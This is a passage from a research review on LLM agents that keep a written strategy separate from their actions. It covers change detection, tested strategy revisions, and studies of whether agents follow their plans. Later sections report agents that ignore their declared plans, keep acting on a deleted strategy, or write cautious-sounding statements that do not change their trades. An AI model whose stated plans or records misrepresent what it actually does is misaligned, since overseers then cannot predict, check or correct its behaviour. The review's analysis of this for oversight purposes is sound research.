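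Another experiment shows that holding the weights fixed isn't always enough. Keddouri and colleagues took a team that succeeded 80% of the time, changed its weights abruptly once, and trained it for 5,000 more episodes without changing them again. They did this with three different instructions, and success fell to between 0% and 0.5% each time. The extra training also used a different learning rate and amount of exploration, so the new weights may not be the whole cause.

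Blending the old strategy with the new one would soften the change, but it works only for strategies made of numbers. A shop can raise its minimum margin gradually from 15% to 20%, but it can't average "match the cheapest rival" with "clear the stock at any price". When a language model writes its strategy in words, the designer can instead keep each version for longer or limit how much of the text may change at once. AllPath does the latter by protecting some fields of its strategy files.

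## Whether the separation helps when the environment changes

Designers recommend the separation most strongly for changing environments, despite the risk of a stale strategy. Yi Hu (2026; not the Hu who led the work on GLIDER) describes the benefits they expect in *An LLM-Agent Framework for Adaptive Task Decomposition and Continual Strategy Updating*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the proposed design, a language model divides a goal into subtasks, and feedback from the environment keeps adjusting the agent's policy. The agent is supposed to stay coherent when goals change, recover quickly from errors and make steadier decisions.

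Hu tested the agent on ALFRED, a simulated home in which agents carry out household instructions. It completed 63.4% of tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best of four other systems, and its error recovery rate was 39.5%, compared with 31.2%. But Hu describes no experiment in which the rules change partway through a task. The additional tests vary the learning rate, the number of levels in the task breakdown and the noise in the agent's observations. Noise makes a situation harder to interpret, but it doesn't make the old strategy wrong. The four other systems also come from different fields. For example, MapCoder writes code for programming contests, and Hu doesn't explain how it was adapted to household tasks.

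The evidence for steadier decisions is lower entropy, meaning that the agent spreads its probabilities less widely over the available actions, but an agent that is certain of the wrong action also has low entropy. It also isn't clear that Hu's agent separates strategy from action, because the policy receives a correction after every step and there is no rule for how long a list of subtasks stays in force. The preprint fairly summarizes what designers hope such agents will do, but its experiments don't test whether they do it.

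### Which level has to respond

An executor can handle a change if it can observe the change and the current strategy already implies a sensible response. Otherwise, the agent needs a new strategy. The online shop's policy is to match the cheapest rival but never charge less than 15% above cost. Every kind of change could put the shop in either situation.

| Kind of change | The executor can absorb it | The shop needs a new strategy |
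|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | The cost of a kettle creeps up from £20 to £22, and the minimum price rises with it to £25.30 | Customers slowly come to care more about delivery time than price |
| Abrupt change | The cheapest rival closes, and the executor matches the next cheapest | A price-comparison site starts ranking shops by delivery speed overnight |
| Recurring regime | Christmas comes round again, and the policy already has a rule for it | The shop has its first Christmas |
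| Responsive opponent | A rival matches every price cut, and the policy already says when to stop cutting | A rival's agent learns the shop's minimum price and stays 10p below it |

The separation probably helps most when the same conditions recur. For example, after the first Christmas, the strategy layer can write one rule for December and another for the rest of the year, and the executor can then switch between them by date. The strategy layer has to solve the problem only once, as long as it keeps the old strategy instead of overwriting it.

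Separating slow strategy revision from fast action probably works worst against opponents that learn from the agent's behaviour. A rival can learn a policy more easily if the policy stays the same for weeks. When the agent does revise its policy, the rival changes its behaviour in response, so some of the evidence behind the revision is immediately out of date. None of the studies in this section includes such opponents, so both points rest on reasoning alone.

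The agent's abilities can also change, for example when a company updates the model that acts as executor. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) includes such a change in a grid game where flat agents collect keys and leave through a door. Conditions such as the reliability of moves can shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or more expensive. The best model succeeded in half of the games on the smallest grid. But for the four stronger models, successful games lasted only 23 to 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before the agent's abilities changed. In a layered agent, a weakened executor can make a good strategy look bad, so this kind of change is easy to misread.

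### What it costs to notice

When the executor can't handle a change, the strategy layer has to detect that something is different, find the cause and produce a better strategy.

Noticing is slow if the layer knows only whether tasks succeed. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, and a change lowers this to 60%. The designer accepts a false alarm in 5% of checks and requires a check to catch a real fall of this size 80% of the time. With a known baseline and the usual normal approximation, the number of episodes needed is

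$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0 = 0.8$ is the old success rate, $p_1 = 0.6$ is the new one, and the two constants come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The result is 28.6, so the check takes 29 episodes. It raises the alarm if 19 or fewer of them succeed.

| Success falls from 80% to | Episodes needed to notice |
|---|---|
| 70% | 109 |
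| 60% | 29 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 40% | 8 |

If the environment changes every 20 episodes, the next change arrives before the reviewer has enough evidence of the last one, so it never catches up. Even after a single change, the agent fails about six extra tasks while the evidence accumulates (29 episodes × 0.2 extra failures per episode). This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that counting starts at the moment of the change. If counting starts earlier, successes from before the change offset part of the drop in the success rate.

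This kind of check can miss gradual drift. If the success rate falls by two percentage points a month and the reviewer compares each month only with the one before, the difference will rarely be statistically significant, yet after a year the agent will fail 24 more tasks in every hundred. Comparing each month with a fixed early baseline would reveal the trend.

A strategy layer needs far fewer observations to detect a change in the environment when it has better evidence. A single error message about a missing folder can be more informative than a record of 29 successes and failures. The strategy layer therefore needs access to what the executor observed, not just a summary of success rates.

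### From a sign of change to its cause

Most of the evidence on how well language models recognise and diagnose changes comes from flat agents, which have no separate strategy layer. It is relevant to a strategy layer built from the same models because it shows how well they revise, but it doesn't test whether adding one helps.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal to process files, write programs or train models. Their pipeline, AGNI, has a language model list the assumptions behind successful attempts at a task, such as permission to write to a certain folder. It then breaks one of these assumptions without warning the agent, for instance by making the folder read-only, and leaves the instructions and grading unchanged. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the old solution now fails, an adapted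 solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves it in at least one of several attempts.

Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three benchmarks. Average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones in the first benchmark, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. In the first benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5% against 89.4%) but fewer of the changed ones (61.9% against 74.2%). A designer may therefore pick the wrong model for the strategy layer if the choice is based on results in a stable environment.

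To find out where attempts went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the attempts on the first benchmark. The table gives the share of attempts that reached each stage for two of the models, with their success rates in the last row.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
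| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Both models recognised the change equally often, but in many attempts Grok then failed to diagnose it. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. GPT-5.5, by contrast, succeeded in nearly every attempt where it recognised the change, and most of its failures came from not recognising it. The main difficulty for a stronger strategy layer may therefore be noticing a change, even where a weaker one fails to diagnose it.

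In another experiment, the instructions described the change exactly but gave no advice on how to respond. The models recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average. Because the description told them what had changed, most of the loss seems to come from failing to notice the change or identify it as the cause, before the agent has to find a new approach.

These figures are biased towards GPT-5.5, which built the changed tasks, filtered out those it could never solve and judged the stages. The changes are also small and tied to one task, whereas a strategy layer may have to work out why a whole month went badly.

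Extra reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks with little reasoning and 61.9% with a lot. This gives some support for a strategy layer that reasons for longer than an executor could at every step. But Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount of reasoning, and dropped from 74.7% to 70.8% with more.

Training can also help, if the training environments vary. Singh and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary terminal tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones. When half of the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, the model succeeded on 59.8% of the original test tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones. Success on changed tasks rose further, to 37.9%, when the model also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting,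 diagnosing, revising or verifying. Rewarding particular patterns of these labels added little, and one reward lowered success on changed tasks to 25.1%.

A terminal often reports an error when an assumption fails, but in many environments the only sign is that results get worse. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 episodes of this kind, set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each, a flat agent handles 12 batches of eight cases. It reads eight numbers about each case and picks one of four responses, from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and in which direction. Between batches, the agent can test the rule on cases it makes up. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. One number that mattered is replaced by another, and the effect of a third reverses.

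On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and the other six models between 8.1 and 52.9. Six of the eight models had learned something before the change, and they lost 26.9 points on average in the first batch after it. Over the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Agents described the rule before the change and again at the end, and in 36.3% of the eligible episodes they gave the same description both times. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

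The rule contains no randomness, so an agent that repeats an old test and gets a different answer knows that the rule has changed. One well-chosen test can be as informative as 29 episodes. Most models tended to identify the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more tests. But repetition isn't sufficient, since Gemini was clearly better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at identifying what had changed, even though it repeated about 10 tests per episode and DeepSeek about 16. Requiring all models to run more tests lowered the average score by 2.0 points.

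Agents more often noticed that a new number mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. In 17.7% of episodes they fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% they fully identified the reversal but missed the replacement. In the shop example, an agent would learn that delivery time matters but still assume that a lower price always brings more sales.

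The rule change accounts for only part of the low scores. Removing it raised the average score by 6.2 points. Keeping the rule change but letting the agents see the cases they had already handled, which the benchmark normally removes from their context, raised the average by 9.4 points. A strategy layer that keeps good records might help in the same way, but records from before a change can also mislead the agent. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the extra history and ran far fewer tests of its own.

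### Whether the new strategy is better

An agent can notice a change, explain it plausibly and still write a worse strategy. Testing for this requires comparing a layered agent with the same agent under a fixed strategy. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides this comparison for trading.

Their executor is a language model that divides a simulated portfolio among 15 large American companies and cash at the end of each trading day. It can look up prices, search the news and run code. Its strategy is the text of its instructions, which cover how to use these tools, check evidence and limit risk. Every five trading days, a second call to the same model reads the executor's decisions, its stated reasons and the resulting returns, and rewrites the instructions. The comparison agent has the same tools, but its hand-written instructions never change, so it is flat by the definition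 used here.

The table shows the return in each test month, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the return from buying equal amounts of all 15 stocks at the start and holding them.

| Month and market | Model | Fixed | Revised | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, sideways | GPT-5-mini | 3.30% | 5.10% | 4.11% |
| April 2025, fall and recovery | GPT-5-mini | −4.71% | −6.60% | −2.48% |
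| September 2025, rising | GPT-5-mini | 4.86% | 6.84% | 5.79% |
| November 2025, falling | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.24% | −1.07% | 0.09% |
| February 2026, sideways | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.29% | 2.92% | 0.23% |
| April 2026, rising | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.73% | 3.69% | 9.23% |

The revised policy earned more than the fixed agent with tools in four of the six months and beat buying and holding in three. In April 2026 it also fell far behind a fixed agent without tools, which earned 11.64%. Its returns varied more from run to run than those of the fixed agent with tools in five of the six months, so revision seems to have made the outcome less predictable.

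Most of these months had one kind of market throughout. April 2025 is the exception, with a sharp fall followed by a recovery, so it is the best test of adaptation within a run. The revised policy did worse than the fixed one that month. Its response to the change looked sensible, since it started to compute measures of extreme losses, which suit a falling market and which the fixed agent never used. It also held an average of 27.1% of the portfolio in cash, compared with 17.1% for the fixed agent, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra cash may have made it miss part of the recovery. That would be a case of staleness, with caution learned in the fall carrying over into the rise. But staleness can't fully explain the cash holdings, because the revised agent held 40.1% in cash in April 2026, when the market rose.

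Returns are also very weak evidence for the strategy layer to learn from. Suppose a change lowers a portfolio's average daily return by 0.1 percentage points, about 2 points a month, while returns typically vary by 1 point from day to day. A check with the same error rates as before would need about 620 trading days to detect the drop, so five days of returns are almost no evidence of whether the layer's policy is good. Anything useful the layer learns in that time has to come from the executor's reasoning, such as a purchase based on news that prices didn't confirm. That is a good reason to give the layer records of that reasoning.

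Frequent revision should then mostly add noise, and the results of testing different revision intervals fit this. The returns below are averages over the three months in 2025 with GPT-5-mini.

| Revision interval | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.16% |
| 3 days | 0.97% |
| 5 days | 1.78% |
| 7 days | 1.54% |
| Never (fixed policy, same tools) | 1.15% |

By this measure, revising every day or every three days was worse than never revising. Only daily revision had a lower Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by the variability of returns) than never revising. The main tests used the five-day interval, which did best in these same months, so their results may be slightly optimistic.

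Kim and colleagues also tried revision without tools. The agent received prices and news in its prompt, and the strategy layer could change only how it interpreted them. Revision then lowered returns in five months out of six. It apparently helped only when a new strategy could change what the executor investigated and calculated. With tools, the gain continued in a longer test of 50 trading days, again with GPT-5-mini, in which the revised policy earned 10.56% and the fixed one 8.88%. Both models in the study were well behind the best available models by the time it appeared. Stronger models might write better revisions, but they would still face the same noise.

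### Testing a revision before using it

If a language model sometimes writes worse strategies, the designer can test each one before it takes effect. AllPath's checks on its trading rules cover the form of a revision, such as which fields it may alter. An acceptance test instead compares the new strategy's performance with the old one's and rejects the new strategy if it performs worse.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) builds such a test into a layered agent for video streaming. A video player downloads a film in four-second chunks and chooses the picture quality of each, but high quality may stall the film on a slow connection. ReForge contains five existing methods for making this choice and never alters them. Its strategy is a short list of rules for selecting a method, such as using one when recent download speeds are very high and another otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the rules when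 the player starts to serve a new kind of network. Between revisions, ordinary code applies them.

The score for a film goes up with picture quality and down with stalls and abrupt changes of quality. Let $Q(z, u)$ be the average score of rules $z$ on network $u$, and let $E$ be the set of networks served so far. New rules $z'$ replace $z$ only if they meet two conditions:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{u \in E} Q(z', u) \ge \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{u \in E} Q(z, u) + 0.01$$

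$$Q(z', u) \ge Q_u^{\text{best}} - 0.01 \quad \text{for every } u \in E$$

The first requires a real improvement on average. The second prevents forgetting by not allowing the score on any network to fall noticeably below $Q_u^{\text{best}}$, the best score that any rules in use have achieved on that network.

He and Liu started with rules written for five sets of 3G recordings, then added four other networks one at a time, including 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi. The average score over all nine rose from 1.43 to 1.79. The best single method scored 1.66 without any strategy layer, and choosing the best method for each network in hindsight would have scored 1.86. On the original 3G networks, the score barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. Of the model's 40 proposals, 12 passed the test.

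Part of the gain came from the executor's ability to handle later changes. The first revision, made in response to the 4G network, switched to a different method at very high speeds. This also raised the score on the 5G network from 1.43 to 3.76 before that network arrived, because the new rule depended on speed rather than on the particular network.

The comparison without an acceptance test used a small neural network in place of the written rules. After retraining on each new network, its score on the old 3G networks fell from 1.548 to 1.436. With the test, all 24 retrained versions failed, so the original stayed in use. It scored 1.496 overall, slightly below the 1.518 reached by retraining without the test. An acceptance test can thus prevent harm by blocking all adaptation. He and Liu didn't run the language model without the test, so we don't know how much it would have forgotten.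 The test did reject four of the language model's proposals because they lowered performance on an earlier network.

Other ways of revising the rules also did well under the same test. Random changes followed by selection reached a score of 1.77, only slightly worse than the language model's, but each round took 83 minutes, compared with 2.6 minutes for the language model.

The test requires data and delays any change of rules. For each new network, ReForge needs 16 recorded episodes, or about 51 minutes of video, and the old rules remain in force while it collects them. Each test then takes about 40 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 4.6 hours on an ordinary processor. The simulator replays the same episodes for the old and new rules, so most of the random variation cancels out. Otherwise, that variation would hide a difference of 0.01, since the average score of a single method varies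 by 0.026 from one set of 8,192 episodes to another.

Averaging causes a less obvious delay. With seven networks in service, a revision that helps only one must improve that network's score by at least 0.07 to raise the average by 0.01, and with nine it needs 0.09. In the run that He and Liu describe in detail, the model proposed a rule for the 5G network that failed the test for this reason. The rule took effect two arrivals later, when the model combined it with improvements for other networks. The delay did little harm because the rule's benefit was small, but an agent that serves a hundred networks could hardly ever make a revision for just one.

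ReForge also doesn't have to detect changes, because the program knows when a new network has arrived. The shop would have to detect them and has no simulator of its customers. If success has fallen from 80% to 60%, detecting the drop takes 29 episodes. Confirming that a new policy has restored success to 80% takes another 33, assuming the same error rates and a known baseline of 60%. So the environment would have to stay the same for more than 60 episodes before the agent could benefit from a tested revision.

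Replaying old episodes works for streaming because connection speed depends little on which picture quality the player picks. In a market, however, rivals react to prices, so a replay of last month would test a lower price only against the rivals' old prices and miss the price war that follows.

The condition against forgetting helps when regimes recur, because it protects the rules for December all year. After a permanent change, it can block a policy the shop needs by testing it against a market that no longer exists. For example, if customers have stopped choosing by price for good, the shop needs a policy that would have done worse last year, and the test would reject it. The designer therefore has to remove old regimes from the test at some point, and will sometimes remove one that later returns.

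## What a readable strategy tells an observer

ReForge can test a revision because it has a simulator and recorded episodes. Most agents have neither, but a person can still read a new strategy before the agent acts on it. Designers often count this as a distinct benefit of separating strategy from action. Both flat and separated agents leave a long record of actions, but a separated agent also has a short statement of its approach that people can check in advance.

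### The argument and its premises

The owner of the online shop can read on Sunday that the policy is to match the cheapest rival, subject to a minimum price, and expect to know how the agent will set prices all week. That expectation depends on four premises:

- The policy is in words, and the owner and the executor interpret them in the same way.
- The executor receives this policy, not an older or altered version.
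- The executor follows the policy.
- The policy covers the behaviour that matters to the owner.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. A policy that reads "use profile 7" is useless to an owner who doesn't know what profile 7 is. The executor may still be using last week's file. It may charge £22 for a kettle when the policy sets a minimum of £23. Or it may price every kettle correctly but fill the shop's front page with the highest-margin products, because the policy covers only prices.

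Legibility, faithfulness and steerability are separate properties. A strategy is legible if people can read it. It is faithful to the degree that it determines the agent's actions, so a clear plan that the executor ignores is legible but not faithful. A list of numbers that fully controls a robot is faithful, but people can't read it. An agent is steerable if a person can rewrite its strategy and get the behaviour the new text describes. An agent whose strategy is both legible and faithful may still be hard to steer, for example if its executor can follow only plans like those its own strategy layer writes.

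Comparing the text with the actions isn't enough to establish faithfulness, because the same observation usually reaches both levels. Suppose a household agent picks up a dirty knife, writes the subgoal "clean the knife" and walks to the sink. The subgoal may have caused it to walk there. But the agent might have walked there whatever the subgoal was, in which case the text and the action agree only because the dirty knife caused both.

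### A test of faithfulness

An observer can separate these cases by changing the strategy and nothing else. The test described here is an illustration, and none of the studies in this section runs it in this form. Take a recorded state $s$, give the executor the strategy $z$ and note the probability of each action. Then replace $z$ with a different strategy $z'$, keep everything else the same, and measure how far the probabilities move:

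$$D(s; z, z') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid s, z) - \pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid s, z')\big|$$

This is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if the executor never takes the same action under both strategies.

Suppose the shop can charge £22, £23 or £26 for a kettle. The executor picks these prices with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the usual policy and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under a policy of holding out for a higher margin. The distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, which is 0.1. Swapping the policies therefore needs to change the price in only one case out of ten, so the text hardly matters in this state. If the probabilities had gone from (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the distance would have been 0.85 and the text would have mattered a great deal.

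A small distance is evidence against faithfulness only if the two strategies call for different actions. Matching the cheapest rival and undercutting everyone except the cheapest rival can lead to the same price, and a faithful executor would then act the same after the swap. A large distance supports faithfulness only if the probabilities move towards the action that the new strategy recommends. They should also stay roughly the same when the observer only rewords the old strategy. One reason to include this control is the earlier finding that synonyms in a ReAct prompt can hurt performance.

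Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities of their actions, so the observer has to run each version many times and count how often it takes each action. Too few runs will make an irrelevant text look important. With 20 runs per version, two versions with the same action probabilities, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), would appear to differ by about 0.15 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 runs, the figure falls to about 0.02.

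Small effects can also accumulate. If a swap has a 10% chance of changing the action at each step, the chance that it changes at least one of 20 actions can be as high as 88%, and a single changed action may alter the rest of the episode. An observer who cares about the final outcome should therefore also compare whole episodes.

### Programming agents and the plan in their prompt

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether agents follow plans (a different Liu led the work on BRACE). It covers 21,120 attempts by SWE-agent to fix real software bugs. SWE-agent lets a language model read, edit and run code, and the researchers ran it with four different models.

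SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and validate the edit with tests. People wrote this plan, so by the definition used here it is part of the task and the agent is flat. The study is still useful because an executor that fails to follow its designers' plan may well fail to follow one from a strategy layer.

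Liu and colleagues labelled every action with its phase and scored each attempt for compliance:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{coverage} \times \text{order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur. Order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent does things outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. One agent read the code, edited it and submitted the result without writing any tests. Its coverage and order are both 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its compliance is 0.63, which seems high for an agent that skipped half the plan.

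Compliance varied widely between models, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Devstral-small, a model specialised in programming, followed the phases in order but added its own steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy.

When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same four phases, and GPT-5 mini still followed some of them. The models had presumably learned this routine in training, so much of their apparent adherence to the plan is not evidence that the plan controlled their behavior.

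DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, followed the plan least closely, but its success rate fell substantially without it. The plan evidently influenced its work without determining the order of its actions. A compliance score therefore doesn't show whether an agent uses its plan or needs it.

Smaller changes to the plan come closer to the swap test. One version left out the instruction to reproduce the bug. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small then reproduced bugs less consistently than they had with no plan, so the incomplete plan suppressed a useful habit. Their success rates fell notably, although deleting the whole plan had lowered them only a little. Another version put editing the code before writing the test, but Devstral-small often kept to its usual order and wrote the test first, so this version did not change its behaviour much.

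Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than none. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small support this, but those for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 of the 497 main tasks. It did so in 413 tasks when the plan merely asked for a summary of the changes at the end. A request for a summary isn't a bad strategy, so this model seems to have been sensitive to almost any change in its prompt.

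When the program repeated the standard plan every five steps, the success rate rose for all four models, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Liu and colleagues explain that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. The compliance score can't detect this kind of drift because it counts reading any file as work on the first phase, so an agent can score as fully compliant with a four-phase plan and still waste most of its time.

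Reminders help, which suggests that a plan loses influence as more text follows it. A separated agent can avoid this if its program puts the current strategy into every prompt, as HiPER's does. The compliance figures for SWE-agent may so understate how well that agent's executor would follow its strategy.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to unfamiliar work. During training, the models may have seen solutions to some of the main tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that is less likely to overlap with training data, compliance was 13% lower on average. But that comparison uses only 31 tasks, because the models could solve few of the others.

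### Plans that agents write for themselves

An agent might follow its own plan more closely than one that people wrote. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using household chores (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The model first wrote a plan. A ReAct-style executor then received the plan in its prompt but could take any action.

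A program checked whether the agent carried out every step of its plan in the stated order, allowing any number of other actions in between. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Model | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 28.2 | 12.1 | 61.4 |

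Outside WebArena, most attempts departed from the plan. In their summary, Oota and colleagues report that 22–45% of attempts followed it on the other three benchmarks, but that range leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.

Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8–21.4% of those with six or seven. Some of this decline is expected because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that carried out each step with a probability of 0.82 would complete 45% of four-step plans and 25% of seven-step plans. The actual decline is steeper, perhaps because longer plans belong to harder tasks or because their later steps depend more on guesses about what the agent will find.

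An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. If it plans to search the cupboard and then the drawer for a mug, but sees the mug on the table, it should skip both. The check counts this as a failure, and it is one for an observer who relied on the plan to predict the agent's actions.

People also disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld attempts, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as weakly (0.31 and 0.34). These low scores make the exact percentages in the table uncertain. They are also a problem for the transparency argument, because the annotators had both the plan and the full record of actions. If they can't agree on whether the agent followed its plan, a plan in ordinary words is less informative than it looks.

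Oota and colleagues address this by using code to enforce the plan. The model picks one of four kinds of plan, and a matching program then controls the sequence of steps, which ensures that they occur in the planned order. For example, a "hierarchical" program works through a tree of subgoals and hands each one to a worker.

On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48.0% of tasks when it was free to depart from its plan and up to 91.8% when the plan was enforced. But the program that reached 91.8% also tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, so it gets more chances to succeed. The simplest program writes one plan and follows it without revision, so it is the closest test of enforcement alone. With that program, success rose greatly for Gemma, the weakest agent, from 15.3% to 51.5%, but barely changed for Qwen, from 54.0% to 55.0%. DeepSeek-V4 rose from 48.0% to 55.6%.

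Enforcing a plan also doesn't guarantee that the worker completes each step the program issues. Agents with hierarchical plans completed only 79–85% of their steps before they ran out of time, and they finished the whole plan in 30–41% of tasks. A log of issued steps, even in perfect order, therefore records what the agent attempted and may include steps it never completed.

Oota and colleagues also tested whether plans that look good are likely to work. A language model rated the quality of ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the ratings barely correlated with success. The strongest correlation was 0.181, so the ratings accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Most average ratings were above 2.4, which left little room for a correlation, and a human expert might judge better than the model. The test also covered only whether plans succeed. A reader may still be able to spot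 a dangerous or forbidden plan, which is often the reason for reading it.

### Steering an agent with human plans

If a person can replace the agent's plan and get the corresponding behaviour, the plan has some control over the actions. Paglieri and colleagues tried this in Crafter, the survival game in which they had trained an agent to decide when to plan. Collecting diamonds completes the game. None of their agents managed this alone, but the fully trained planning agent did when a person wrote its plans.

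The human plans were short. One was to move east, fight a skeleton and then collect iron ore. Another was for the agent to enter a cave and seal itself in with a stone block for the night, which no agent had done in training. The agent could therefore follow an unfamiliar plan over several steps, not just produce plans that matched its habits.

This ability depended on reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The untrained model and the model that had only imitated recorded games followed plans less consistently and made more mistakes in combat. Reinforcement learning may have made the agent better at following plans, better at fighting or both. Fighting skill matters because a person can't steer an agent to do something its executor can't do.

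The result is better evidence that people can steer the agent with plans than that observers can predict its actions from the plans it writes itself. The human plans gave the agent information about the game that it didn't have. The agent's own plans contain only what the same model could already work out, and they may have less effect on its actions.

Training for efficiency can also remove the text that people would read, as the penalty on planning tokens partly did with this agent. Paglieri and colleagues argue that explicit plans remain necessary for interpretability and control even when the agent no longer needs them to perform well. A designer who wants a readable strategy may therefore have to accept some loss of efficiency to keep it, because the task reward will not preserve it.

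### Behaviour that the strategy doesn't cover

Even an obedient executor makes many choices that its strategy leaves open. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined such choices in two groups of cryptocurrency trading agents over about six months. The first group was 3,505 accounts that traded users' real money for three weeks. The second had 500 to 599 agents, most of them trading simulated money at real prices. Users described a strategy in their own words and set five sliders, including risk and trading frequency. As with SWE-agent's plan, people wrote the text, so it isn't a strategy in the sense used here, but it is what an owner would read to understand the agent.

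The clearest example is a list in the second group's prompts that showed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in assets on the list, compared with 8.9% if they had picked at random. They chose the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't, although the two were in similar market conditions. This held for every style of strategy. An owner could read the strategy text closely without learning that the length of the list affected which assets the agent chose.

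Leverage, the size of a position relative to the trader's own money, is another example. At 5 times leverage, $100 controls a $500 position. Median leverage was 5 times in both calm markets and the most volatile ones, where the risk was far greater. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.43.

In Barton and colleagues' data, when users named a level of leverage in the strategy text, actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The agents seem to have followed the text where it was specific, with the surrounding software determining the rest. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that the software determines behaviour more than anything in the text. The practical lesson for owners is to put a number in the strategy for anything that matters.

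The two groups also differed in which input took priority when the text and a slider conflicted. In the first group, the activity slider kept trading low even when the text contained firm instructions to trade more, while in the second, the text routinely overrode the frequency slider. An observer therefore has to know which input takes priority, and can't learn that from the text or the slider.

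Some agents didn't act on the current strategy. One opened 31 of 32 positions under a deleted strategy, which it still cited three weeks after the deletion. Barton and colleagues list this among the problems with the agents' memory, which suggests that the old strategy was still stored there. An owner who read only the current strategy would not have seen the one the agent was following. AllPath puts version numbers on its rule files, which guards against part of this problem, but only if the executor can't receive an older copy by another route.

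A correct statement in the record may also have no effect on the action. Barton and colleagues tried requiring agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange would force the position closed. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions with such a statement and 1.2% of those without. The statement probably didn't cause the losses, since agents may have been more likely to make it when they intended to take a large risk, but a reader would have been wrong to take it as a sign of caution.

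Finally, the same text and the same market can lead to different trades. Barton and colleagues replayed recorded situations three times each and didn't let the models stay out of the market. One model changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two others did so in roughly 90–95%. Several trades can fit one loosely worded strategy, so these changes aren't necessarily errors, but they mean the strategy was too vague for an observer to predict the trade.

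The company that ran both systems also wrote and published this analysis, and the agents mostly used models from one family. The surrounding software matters outside trading too, though. *How good is your harness?* compares agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best surrounding software improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. That result is about scores, not transparency, but it is another reason to inspect the software along with the strategy.

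### Revisions that leave a reason behind

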